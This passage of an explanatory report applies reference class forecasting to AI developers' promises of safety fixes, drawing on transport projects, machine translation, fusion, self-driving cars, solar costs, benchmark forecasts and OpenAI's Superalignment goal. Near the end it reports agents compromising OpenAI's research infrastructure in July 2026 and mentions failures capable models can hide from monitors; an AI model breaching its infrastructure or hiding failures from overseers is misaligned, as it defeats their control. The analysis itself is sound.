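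Flyvbjerg and Budzier are wary of such reductions. At the planning stage nobody has tested whether a precaution will work, so the adjustment can make the forecast too optimistic again. The same problem arises when an AI developer asks for a smaller uplift because it has a new training method. Describing the method isn't enough to justify a reduction, but a result from it on the agency's own tasks would be.

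HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* still requires officials to adjust explicitly for optimism at the start of an appraisal, including in the time a project will take. They should use their own organisation's past forecast errors if they have them. For transport, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires an outside view based on statistics from similar projects.

### Whether the method improves forecasts

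Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1977 that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. One of the first practical trials came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Ove Arup applied the 57% uplift for rail to the base cost instead and got £400 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that the project eventually overran its costs by 52% in real terms. They also found that its team had claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within the available funding, when there was a 20% risk of exceeding it, based on data the team could have used.

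One tram project can't show that a method works, but the Department for Transport's 2020 report reviews several other tests. For 420 building projects in Turkey, reference class forecasting predicted costs better than conventional methods did, especially at the early stages. Two small studies of British offshore wind farms, with nine and ten projects, found that the method raised the chance of finishing on time and within budget. The report concludes that it beats other methods only if the reference class is similar enough and large enough and the projects are big enough. The best results came from combining it with a detailed estimate of the specific project.

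The government also checked its own uplifts. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that rail cost estimates that included uplifts and contingencies rose by only 7% on average as projects went on. This is good evidence that the uplifts were about the right size for British railways.

Most of this evidence concerns cost, and nearly all of it concerns things engineers already know how to build. Some of it also comes from people with an interest in the result. Flyvbjerg owns Oxford Global Projects, the consulting company that compiled the 2020 report. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, complains that outsiders cannot check the databases behind Flyvbjerg's work because they do not appear to be openly available.

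Chapman collected public data on all 138 major road schemes completed in England between 2001 and 2016. The median cost overrun was 2.4%, and 42% of the schemes cost no more than planned. In the second half of the period the typical scheme cost 6% less than budgeted, which Chapman attributes to better estimating and stricter approval, among other changes. The 2020 report gives a median overrun of 18% for 202 UK road projects. The figures may differ partly because the 2020 report removes any allowance for risk from the original estimate before measuring the overrun, while the road agency's budgets may have included one.

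If Chapman is right, forecasters can learn, and a correction based on their older mistakes will be too large. The same could happen with AI developers. An official who suspects this can give more weight to a developer's recent forecasts, if there are enough of them.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, two researchers in construction management, made a more basic objection in 2018. They disputed the claim that overruns come mainly from planners deceiving themselves or others. They argued that projects change after approval because clients ask for more, the ground differs from what was expected and builders have to redo work, so comparing the final cost with an early estimate may mean comparing two different projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in 2019 that governments, academics and audit offices around the world measure overruns from the estimate at the time of the decision to build.

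Both sides have a point, but they disagree mostly about why projects finish late. If projects usually finish late because clients ask for more, a planner should expect the next one to be late even if nobody was biased. The cause matters when a developer claims to be an exception. If most delays in similar projects came from changing requirements, a developer with a fixed criterion for when the problem counts as solved could fairly ask for a smaller correction to its forecast. A fixed criterion would not help its case much if the delays came from optimism.

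### Choosing between rival classes

The two IT rows in the table above show how much the choice of reference class can matter. When the developer's 24-month forecast is adjusted using IT projects worldwide, the median estimate is still 24 months and the 80th percentile is 38. With UK IT projects, the figures are 36 and 58 months. About half of the projects worldwide ran late, compared with about eight in ten in the UK. The developer would prefer to use the worldwide class, while a cautious official would prefer the UK one.

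Neither a broad nor a narrow class of past projects is simply the correct comparison. Kahneman and Tversky describe the trade-off for a new book, which a publisher could compare with others by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. The broadest class gives the most reliable statistics, but many of its books are not much like the new one. The narrowest is the most natural comparison but may contain very few books.

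Estimates from small reference classes are also unstable. UK guidance from 2004 used 46 rail projects and recommended adding 40% to cost estimates for an even chance of staying within budget. In 2020, with 355 projects, the median overrun was 19%, so an even chance required adding only 19%. The uplift for an 80% chance of staying within budget changed little, from 57% to 60%.

The official can reduce disputes by writing down the plausible classes, and the rule for including a case, before looking up how the cases turned out. The official can then run the calculation with each class. There is no need to settle which class is better unless they lead to different decisions, in which case the official can give each some weight. Weighting the two IT classes equally would average their 50% and 20% chances of finishing on time to about 35%, compared with the developer's 80%.

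People also use the outside view much more loosely than this. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, advises asking how long similar projects took "without considering any of the special properties of this project". The essay limits this advice to projects broadly similar to earlier ones, but people often forget the limit. In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that people were using "outside view" for almost any analogy, trend or appeal to expert opinion, and that the evidence for reference class forecasting does not support all of these uses.

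The objection is a good one. Someone who says that AI will be made safe because engineers made aeroplanes safe is using a reference class of one, and so is someone who says that AI safety will go the way of fusion power. Both picked their case after deciding on the answer. A proper reference class has a rule for membership, a list of cases and a count of outcomes, including the ones that don't fit. Kahneman and Tversky claimed only that such information gives some protection against completely unrealistic predictions, and a single analogy cannot provide even that.

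### Late or never

All the overruns so far come from finished projects. Flyvbjerg's transport classes contain only completed projects, which makes sense for roads, since almost any road can be built if the money lasts. But a research problem may have no solution, or none that anyone finds in a useful time, and the percentages in the table leave out this possibility. Even in the thesis study, four of the 37 students had not submitted two semesters after the telephone call, and the average of 55.5 days does not include them.

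Flyvbjerg retells a story of Kahneman's that shows the difference. Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum for a new subject. Each member privately estimated how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall similar teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought that Kahneman's team was slightly below average, but this knowledge had not affected the expert's own estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

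No single overrun percentage can describe that record. It contains two facts, a 60% chance of ever finishing and a delay of many years for those who did. A forecast for a research problem needs the same two parts:

chance of a solution by a date = chance that one ever comes × chance that it comes by that date, if it comes at all

Suppose the official thinks that developers eventually solve 70% of problems like this one, and assume that 20% of the solved problems were solved on time. Both figures are invented. The other figures come from the earlier example.

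| Months from now | Share of eventual solutions that have arrived | Overall chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20% | 14% |
| 36 | 50% | 35% |
| 60 | 80% | 56% |

The date by which there is an even chance of a solution moves from 36 months to about 53, if the share of solutions grows steadily between the last two rows. The chance can never rise above 70%, so it no longer reaches 80% by any date. Adding another year or two to the schedule would be a mistaken response to the risk that the problem is never solved, because extra time does not reduce that risk.

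The 70% is difficult to estimate because the record of a problem that has been open for ten years looks the same whether someone will solve it next year or nobody ever will. Leaving open problems out of the class makes the forecast too optimistic, while counting them all as failures makes it too pessimistic.

For most plans, the agency needs to know whether the fix will arrive within, say, five years, and what happens after that hardly affects the decision. The official can therefore collect every forecast of a solution made at least five years ago and count how many of the problems were solved within five years of the forecast, without working out whether the other solutions are late or impossible. The official should include forecasts that people have stopped mentioning, and should count a problem as solved only if the solution met the test in the original forecast.

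Kahneman and Tversky thought that some questions had no usable class, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. A class made up only of leukaemia cures would be empty, but they also advised changing the quantity, so the official can instead count how often researchers in many fields were right about when they would solve a hard problem. Few forecasts about AI safety are five years old yet, so most of the cases have to come from other technologies.

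## Insiders' forecasts of technical solutions outside AI

People remember forecasts of flying cars because they failed, and forget most forecasts that came true on time, so a reference class built from memory would contain too many failures. Researchers have avoided this by checking every forecast in a set of old documents, or by asking people for forecasts about their own projects and waiting for the results.

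### How old forecasts scored

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast usually counted as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the period it covered, so a 1990 forecast for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time. By method, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%, while random guesses would have succeeded about 21% of the time.

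The 16% is weaker evidence against experts than it looks. Nearly all of those forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, and the gap between 16% and 21% could be due to chance. Some forecasts were also hard to score. One predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned the study, found it difficult to learn from the results.

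Among the 236 of 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis for which timing could be compared, Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This seems to contradict the planning fallacy, but the comparison leaves out predicted events that have not happened, because nobody can measure their delay. Only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true, on average about six years earlier than predicted, and the experts were too optimistic about the other 39.

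Other studies of this kind disagree about how well experts do. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true, and that specialists predicted their own field no better than other people did. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) judged forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020 to be quite accurate. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. If that holds generally, a planner can trust a developer's forecast that a problem will be solved more than the developer's forecast of when.

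Forecast accuracy also varies by field. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they expected by the year 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright later had eight experts grade the list. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived by 2000, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not tell why from their data.

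### Forecasts about one's own project

Most of those forecasters were predicting what other people would do. A developer who promises a fix is more like a doctor running a clinical trial, who knows the details and controls much of the work. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of newly registered trials to estimate the probability of three outcomes (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*).

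| Outcome | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment shows a statistically significant benefit | 104 | 60% | 43% |
| The trial recruits as many patients as planned | 281 | 79% | 43% |
| The trial finishes collecting its main data on time | 536 | 72% | 13% |

The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The investigators scored 0.25 on whether the treatment would work and 0.52 on whether the trial would finish on time. Answering 27% for every trial, the share of similar trials that finish on time, would have scored 0.14 on the second question.

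The investigators' inside knowledge helped them predict whether a treatment would work, but hardly helped them predict whether the trial would finish on time. When one trial showed a benefit and another did not, the leader of the successful trial had given the higher probability of benefit about 76% of the time. The equivalent figure for finishing on time was 55%, barely better than chance.

Only 17% of the investigators replied to the survey, and a trial that closed a day late counted as late. Still, the investigators had little to gain from exaggerating in a short academic survey, so many probably believed their answers. Outsiders can overcorrect here too. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes Muench's Third Law, a rule that planners should divide the promised number of patients by at least ten, but 43% of the trials in Benjamin and colleagues' sample recruited everyone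 they had planned to.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 52 weapons programmes in its 2006 *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs*. Only 10% had shown all their critical technologies working in the intended environment before development began. Those programmes' development costs rose by an average of 4.8% over the first full estimate, compared with 34.9% for programmes that began with immature technology. GAO found a similar gap a year later, 2.6% against 32.3%. GAO's explanation was that successful developers finish inventing before they promise a product, because they know "invention cannot be scheduled".

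The 10% is about five programmes, and ambitious programmes may overrun for reasons other than immature technology. But the problem persists. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of 40 programmes that joined a fast track between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, although the track is meant to take no more than five years. At least two have already run a year or more late. The F-15EX fighter, which began with technology that already worked, reached full-rate production within five years.

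### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine printed the English almost at once. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computer translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". Cuthbert Hurd of IBM said the company would design a special translating machine within the same period, as Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times. Dostert added that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one.

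The demonstration was real, and *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains how it worked. The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. For the Russian stem "ugl-", for example, the dictionary listed both "angle" and "coal", with a code that made the program check the ending that followed. The program printed "angle" if the ending was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya". One newspaper reported a prediction that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

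Dostert's team had chosen the sentences to suit the program. The program never had to choose from more than two translations of a word, and it used only the neighbouring words to choose between them. The sample contained no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. Most of the sentences were about chemistry, and the program could have handled more of those if they followed the same patterns. The twenty or so on other subjects, which impressed reporters most, worked because the team had written dictionary codes for them.

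Government funding began in 1956, and Georgetown hired more than twenty researchers. Within months they abandoned the method used in the demonstration. The five years in Dostert's forecast ended in 1959. Pierce (1965), who chaired a committee reviewing the field for its government sponsors, wrote that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect".

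The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), printed translations of one Russian article by four systems, one of which rendered "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". Scientists who read unedited machine translations of physics papers took 21% longer than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human correction improved the output but removed the saving, since the US Air Force paid $36 per thousand words for corrected machine translation and outside translators charged $33. The committee noted that the samples from 1954 were easier to read than those from ten years later, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

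The researchers lacked a way for a computer to use meaning. Victor Yngve of MIT told the committee that the field needed basic knowledge that nobody had, and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would get it. He was still convinced that fully automatic translation would become practical one day, and anyone with a phone can now use it for free. The methods behind it learn from very large collections of text and draw almost nothing from the six rules.

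Dostert was therefore right that machine translation would be solved, but his timing was off by decades. Many people then made the opposite error of thinking it was hopeless. According to Hutchins (1996), the ALPAC report gave the public this impression and ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. The report itself had said only that practical results were not in sight, and had recommended continuing the research for the sake of science.

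### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. There were good reasons for optimism, since the hydrogen bomb had proved that fusion worked on Earth, and physicists had built a working fission reactor only four years after fission was discovered in 1938.

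A fusion power station, unlike a bomb, has to confine a gas hotter than the centre of the sun, and in the machines of the 1950s the gas escaped much faster than designers had expected. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, and John Cockcroft, the head of the laboratory, was 90% certain that it had. They withdrew the claim within months, after finding that the particles they had detected came from a different process.

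A better design, the Soviet tokamak, became widely known in the late 1960s, and progress was fast for about the next thirty years. In 1997 the JET experiment in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a laser pulse of 2.05 megajoules, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant sells electricity yet.

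A 1976 US government plan forecast that a demonstration fusion plant would run by 1990 with the largest budget and by 2005 with a modest one, but might never run with the smallest. Actual spending fell below even the smallest budget, so nobody has tested the more hopeful forecasts. Fusion researchers can fairly point this out when people joke that their technology is always thirty years away. A planner still needs to know when fusion will arrive with the money it is likely to get. Similarly, if a developer says a problem will be solved in "two years, if we have the staff", a planner needs to account for how likely the developer is to have the staff.

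Slow feedback has also held fusion back. When governments agreed in 2006 to build ITER, a giant tokamak in France, they expected to switch it on in 2016. Under the schedule published in 2024, research will start in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039. Researchers who must wait decades for one result get few chances to correct the design or their forecasts. Some private companies are trying to go faster with smaller machines. One of them, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, so its forecast will be easy to check.

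### Self-driving cars

In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The best one covered about 7 of the 142 miles. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. After this progress, many people expected self-driving cars to be common soon. In September 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to experience one within five years. In August 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel for ride services in 2021. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

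Brin's forecast came true on a generous reading. In April 2017 Waymo, which had grown out of Google's project, began inviting residents of the Phoenix area to use its cars, but with an employee at the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, in part of the same area. Ford and Musk were wrong. Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022, and Tesla's first robotaxis didn't carry passengers until June 2025, when a small number began operating in Austin with an employee on board. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, about a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

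Waymo kept going, and by early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Self-driving cars have therefore arrived, but several years later than forecast, and most places still have no such service.

The delay came largely from the gap between driving well in ordinary traffic and driving as safely as a person. A car that completes a hundred-mile demonstration has shown that it can handle ordinary traffic, but almost nothing about how it would respond to a child running out from behind a van or a police officer waving cars through a red light. American drivers in the mid-2010s had about 1.1 fatal accidents or deaths per 100 million miles, depending on how one counts. By the same arithmetic that gave the official's evaluator 30,000 tasks to check, a car would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident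 that it was no worse than those drivers.

### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Forecasters of solar power, by contrast, underestimated progress. Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a total fall of about 80%, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate.

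A simple formula would have done better. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − fall per doubling)ⁿ

If the fall per doubling is 20%, five doublings bring the cost down to about a third. Meng, Way and colleagues tested this formula and a similar one based on time against expert surveys in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They generated forecasts for six energy technologies as if from various past years, then compared them with actual costs in 2019. The formulas came closer than the experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers cautioned that they had studied one period and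 a group of related technologies. The six results are therefore not independent tests.

The experts may have been protecting their reputations. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that prices will fall 80% in ten years, even though solar prices had done so. Gambhir also warned that prices could stop falling, because a polysilicon shortage had just raised them, but the increase was temporary. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 review of the data, found that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

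Some experts have called a technical advance impossible or very distant shortly before someone achieved it. *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on how this happens, quotes Wilbur Wright's admission that he told Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Hardly anyone knew more about flying machines than Wright, but he and Orville flew two years later. The essay suggests that he mistook his failure to see a solution for evidence that it was far away. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the first reactor was running by the end of 1942.

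People recall and collect stories like these because they are surprising. Physicists have always been right that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, but nobody lists those forecasts as successes. Some of the famous errors may not be errors. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, had earlier called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility, and explained when pressed that this meant about 10%. Events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, and *Failures in technology forecasting*, an essay that disputes several such stories, suggests that Fermi's forecast was at most a minor failure.

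### Known paths and missing ideas

Making solar panels cheaper and translating languages by machine in the 1950s were different kinds of problem. A problem is on a known path when people can list the remaining steps and each step improves a measure they care about. Solar manufacturers knew how to make cells thinner, waste less silicon and build bigger factories, and they could watch the cost fall. A problem has a missing idea when nobody can describe a set of steps that would solve it. Machine translation was missing an idea in 1954, because no amount of work on dictionary codes would have produced a program that could interpret the meaning of a sentence.

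*Overconfident Pessimism* quotes two researchers, Armstrong and Sotala, who similarly distinguish "grind" from "insight". Video games come out later than planned, but seldom absurdly late, because making one is mostly grind. Their example of insight is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They ask how anyone could estimate how long a proof would take, and say mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem because they know how hard insight is to predict.

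When a solution depends on an idea no one has had yet, forecasts should be less certain in both directions. The idea may come next year or not for fifty years, and a forecaster who says "at least thirty years" claims as much knowledge as one who says "two". When the path to a solution is known, forecasters can extrapolate from past progress. They usually err by predicting a date that is somewhat too early or, as with solar power, by expecting slower progress than the trend implied.

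It is often hard to tell which kind of problem one has. In 1954 machine translation looked like a problem with a known path, since the next step seemed to be adding more words and rules. It would have helped to give the program a hundred new sentences from a chemistry journal and count how many it translated without new codes. If every new case needs its own repair, the work done so far is a poor guide to how much is left. A problem can also change kind, as fusion did. In 1955 researchers had no good way to confine the gas. By 1970 they had a promising one, and since then fusion has been mostly a slow and expensive engineering problem.

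Experts can help most by describing the work a solution requires. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, published in 2026, reports that experts forecast the costs of new energy technologies poorly but reliably judge how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site. Researchers converted such judgements into expected rates of cost reduction. When they tested this method on solar and wind power, between 83% and 100% of the actual costs fell within or overlapped the projected ranges. An official might likewise learn more by asking a developer's engineers which steps remain, and whether anyone has done them before, than by asking when the problem will be solved.

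### Feedback and reliable use

Fast feedback improves both a technology and the forecasts people make about it. Weather forecasters are unusually well calibrated because they soon find out whether they were right, while the leader of a clinical trial may wait years for a result and then start a different trial. Factories make millions of solar panels, so engineers can try a change and measure its effect within weeks. Waymo's cars likewise encounter new situations every day. ITER's engineers, by contrast, will have spent decades building before their first full experiment.

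Feedback has to come from the conditions in which people will use the technology. The Pentagon objected that GAO's standard for mature technology was too strict, so GAO's 2006 figures cover both standards. The Pentagon counted a technology as mature once it had worked in a "relevant" environment, such as a realistic test range, while GAO required it to have worked in the environment where soldiers would use it. Development costs rose by 34.6% in programmes that met neither standard, by 18.8% in those that met the Pentagon's, and by 4.8% in those that met GAO's. Successful tests under realistic conditions removed some of the risk, but much of the rest remained until the technology had worked in actual use.

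## How AI developers' forecasts have turned out

Some of the dates in AI developers' published forecasts have now passed. Most of the scored forecasts are about capabilities, because anyone can look up results on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. Dated forecasts that a safety problem will be solved are much rarer, and the best-known ones, apart from those about hallucination, are not due until 2027. The official in the opening example wants to know how reliable forecasts of solutions are, but most of the available evidence is about capability forecasts.

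### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in a video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests robustness, meaning whether a model can still identify a small picture after someone has altered it slightly to fool the model. About 60 to 70 people forecast the best score any system would reach by the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025.

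| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. Progress fell short of the forecast only on robustness. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

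One robustness benchmark is weak evidence for that. The result was less than four points below the forecast and within the forecasters' 90% range. The benchmark covers one kind of attack on one set of pictures, and has little to do with whether an AI agent works around its restrictions. A single result can also depend on luck. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a system that came out on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH as well.

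The forecasters were also outsiders predicting other people's work. Their errors show that progress was hard to predict, but they don't show how well developers predict when they will solve their own problems.

Progress stayed ahead of the original forecasts. In 2021 the forecasters expected a MATH score of about 52% in 2025, but the best system reached 69.6% by June 2023. By then other people were forecasting the same benchmarks, and Steinhardt compared their results. The Metaculus crowd did best, closely followed by Steinhardt and then by AI experts in a separate tournament. Generalists with strong records in other subjects did worse. In the first stage of that tournament, they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, and a system passed that score a year early. The contest's own forecasters came last, mainly because they greatly underestimated progress on MMLU.

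Knowing the field therefore seems to have made forecasts more accurate, though perhaps only because the experts wrote down numbers. In the first year, Steinhardt thought experts were worse than the contest's forecasters, but he was judging the experts by informal conversations. The 2023 comparison covered only MATH and MMLU, so it gave no evidence about forecasts of robustness.

Forecasts for 2025 were closer, and some were too high. For its yearly forecasting survey, AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, most of whom had up to five years' experience in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results. The forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), too high for a software repair test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and far too low for a test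 of cybersecurity skills (62% forecast, 82% actual).

The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies were earning $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI found that many forecasters had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expert training.

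Other capability forecasts have erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario written in 2025, described extremely fast progress, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of that pace. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* graded this mostly false, though models' uneven abilities made it hard to grade. By early March 2026, a careful forecaster's mid-January prediction about how long a software task AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

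Nobody asked these forecasters when a safety problem would be solved. Because capabilities have advanced faster than expected, a developer could reasonably argue that fixes will too for failures that shrink as models get better, as hallucination partly has. The argument is weak for failures that better models can hide. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

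### Two OpenAI goals

OpenAI has set one capability goal and one solution goal that are similar enough to compare, since both involve building an AI system that does research.

In October 2025, Sam Altman predicted an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). OpenAI reached the first capability goal on time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, defines a research intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an expert a few days.

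By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked in OpenAI's research organisation. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This fits OpenAI's definition, since interns need supervision too, but it would have disappointed a customer who expected to leave the system alone for a day.

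In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher and have it solve the rest of the problem, an approach Leike still defends. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. In a footnote, it explained that solving the problem included convincing the machine-learning and safety community that it had been solved, which provides part of a criterion for judging whether the goal has been met.

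Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, asked Leike, who then led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, what progress would look like along the way. Leike gave three dates:

- By mid-2025, the team should know which techniques would make an automated alignment researcher trustworthy, so that most of the remaining work was engineering.
- By mid-2026, it should be mostly done with that researcher, if models were capable enough by then.
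- By mid-2027, it should have used the researcher to work out how to align a superintelligence.

Leike therefore expected to find the missing ideas in two years and spend the other two carrying out steps that were already known. Some of this optimism came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Leike had once thought that RLHF might not work in any reasonable time. It worked so well that a model trained with it did better on customers' tasks than a model a hundred times larger trained without it. Yet Leike told Filan that RLHF would not be enough for superintelligence, because it depends on people understanding what the system is doing. Its early success, like that of machine translation in 1954, was on an easier version of the problem.

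Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would work at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money market put the chance of success within four years at 15%. Both estimates could be right, because Leike's had no deadline. If they were, and any solution came from some version of this plan, then a plan that eventually worked would have about an 18% chance (15 ÷ 85) of working within four years. Someone who read the 85% as the chance of meeting the July 2027 deadline would have had far more confidence in that deadline than Leike had expressed.

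OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. One of the six said that the company had never explained how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

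The forecast therefore depended on a condition that OpenAI apparently did not meet, just as the fusion forecasts depended on a larger budget than Congress ever provided. Nobody can tell whether the team would have succeeded with the promised chips. Even so, before relying on a developer's forecast, the official should find out who controls the staff and computing power it depends on, and what happens to those resources if a product falls behind schedule.

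It now looks unlikely that OpenAI's other researchers, or another company's, will solve the problem by July 2027, though they still could. The solution was supposed to come from an automated AI researcher, which OpenAI says could also do alignment research, but the company's own date for that tool is March 2028, eight months later. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know a safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while keeping those systems aligned. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, warned of growing dangers at the same time and called for companies to slow down voluntarily.

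Leike had allowed for some of this delay, telling Filan that if models were not good enough at research in time, the project would take longer "for the best reasons", because the danger would also be further away. This defence is fair as long as capabilities and solutions are both delayed, but the research intern arrived on time, before the safeguards were ready for it. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later paused some training of its newest models while it strengthened its controls.

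These two cases do not show that developers generally meet capability goals and miss solution goals, because the two goals also differed in other ways. The intern goal covered eleven months and the Superalignment goal four years. OpenAI could see every day whether its agents were completing more tasks, and it gained from each improvement. The Superalignment team had to prepare for systems that did not exist yet, and would have had to persuade sceptical outsiders that it had succeeded. Any of these differences could explain the outcomes, and two cases are too few to tell which one mattered.

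### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's roadmap provides more cases because the company sets a date for each goal, often states its confidence, and reports the result. The table shows the goals it had closed by October 19, 2026, with the security experiments listed separately. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

| Goal | Stated confidence | First target date | Outcome |
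|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | High | April 1, 2026 | Two chosen and begun by April 2 |
| Write an internal report on data retention | High | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
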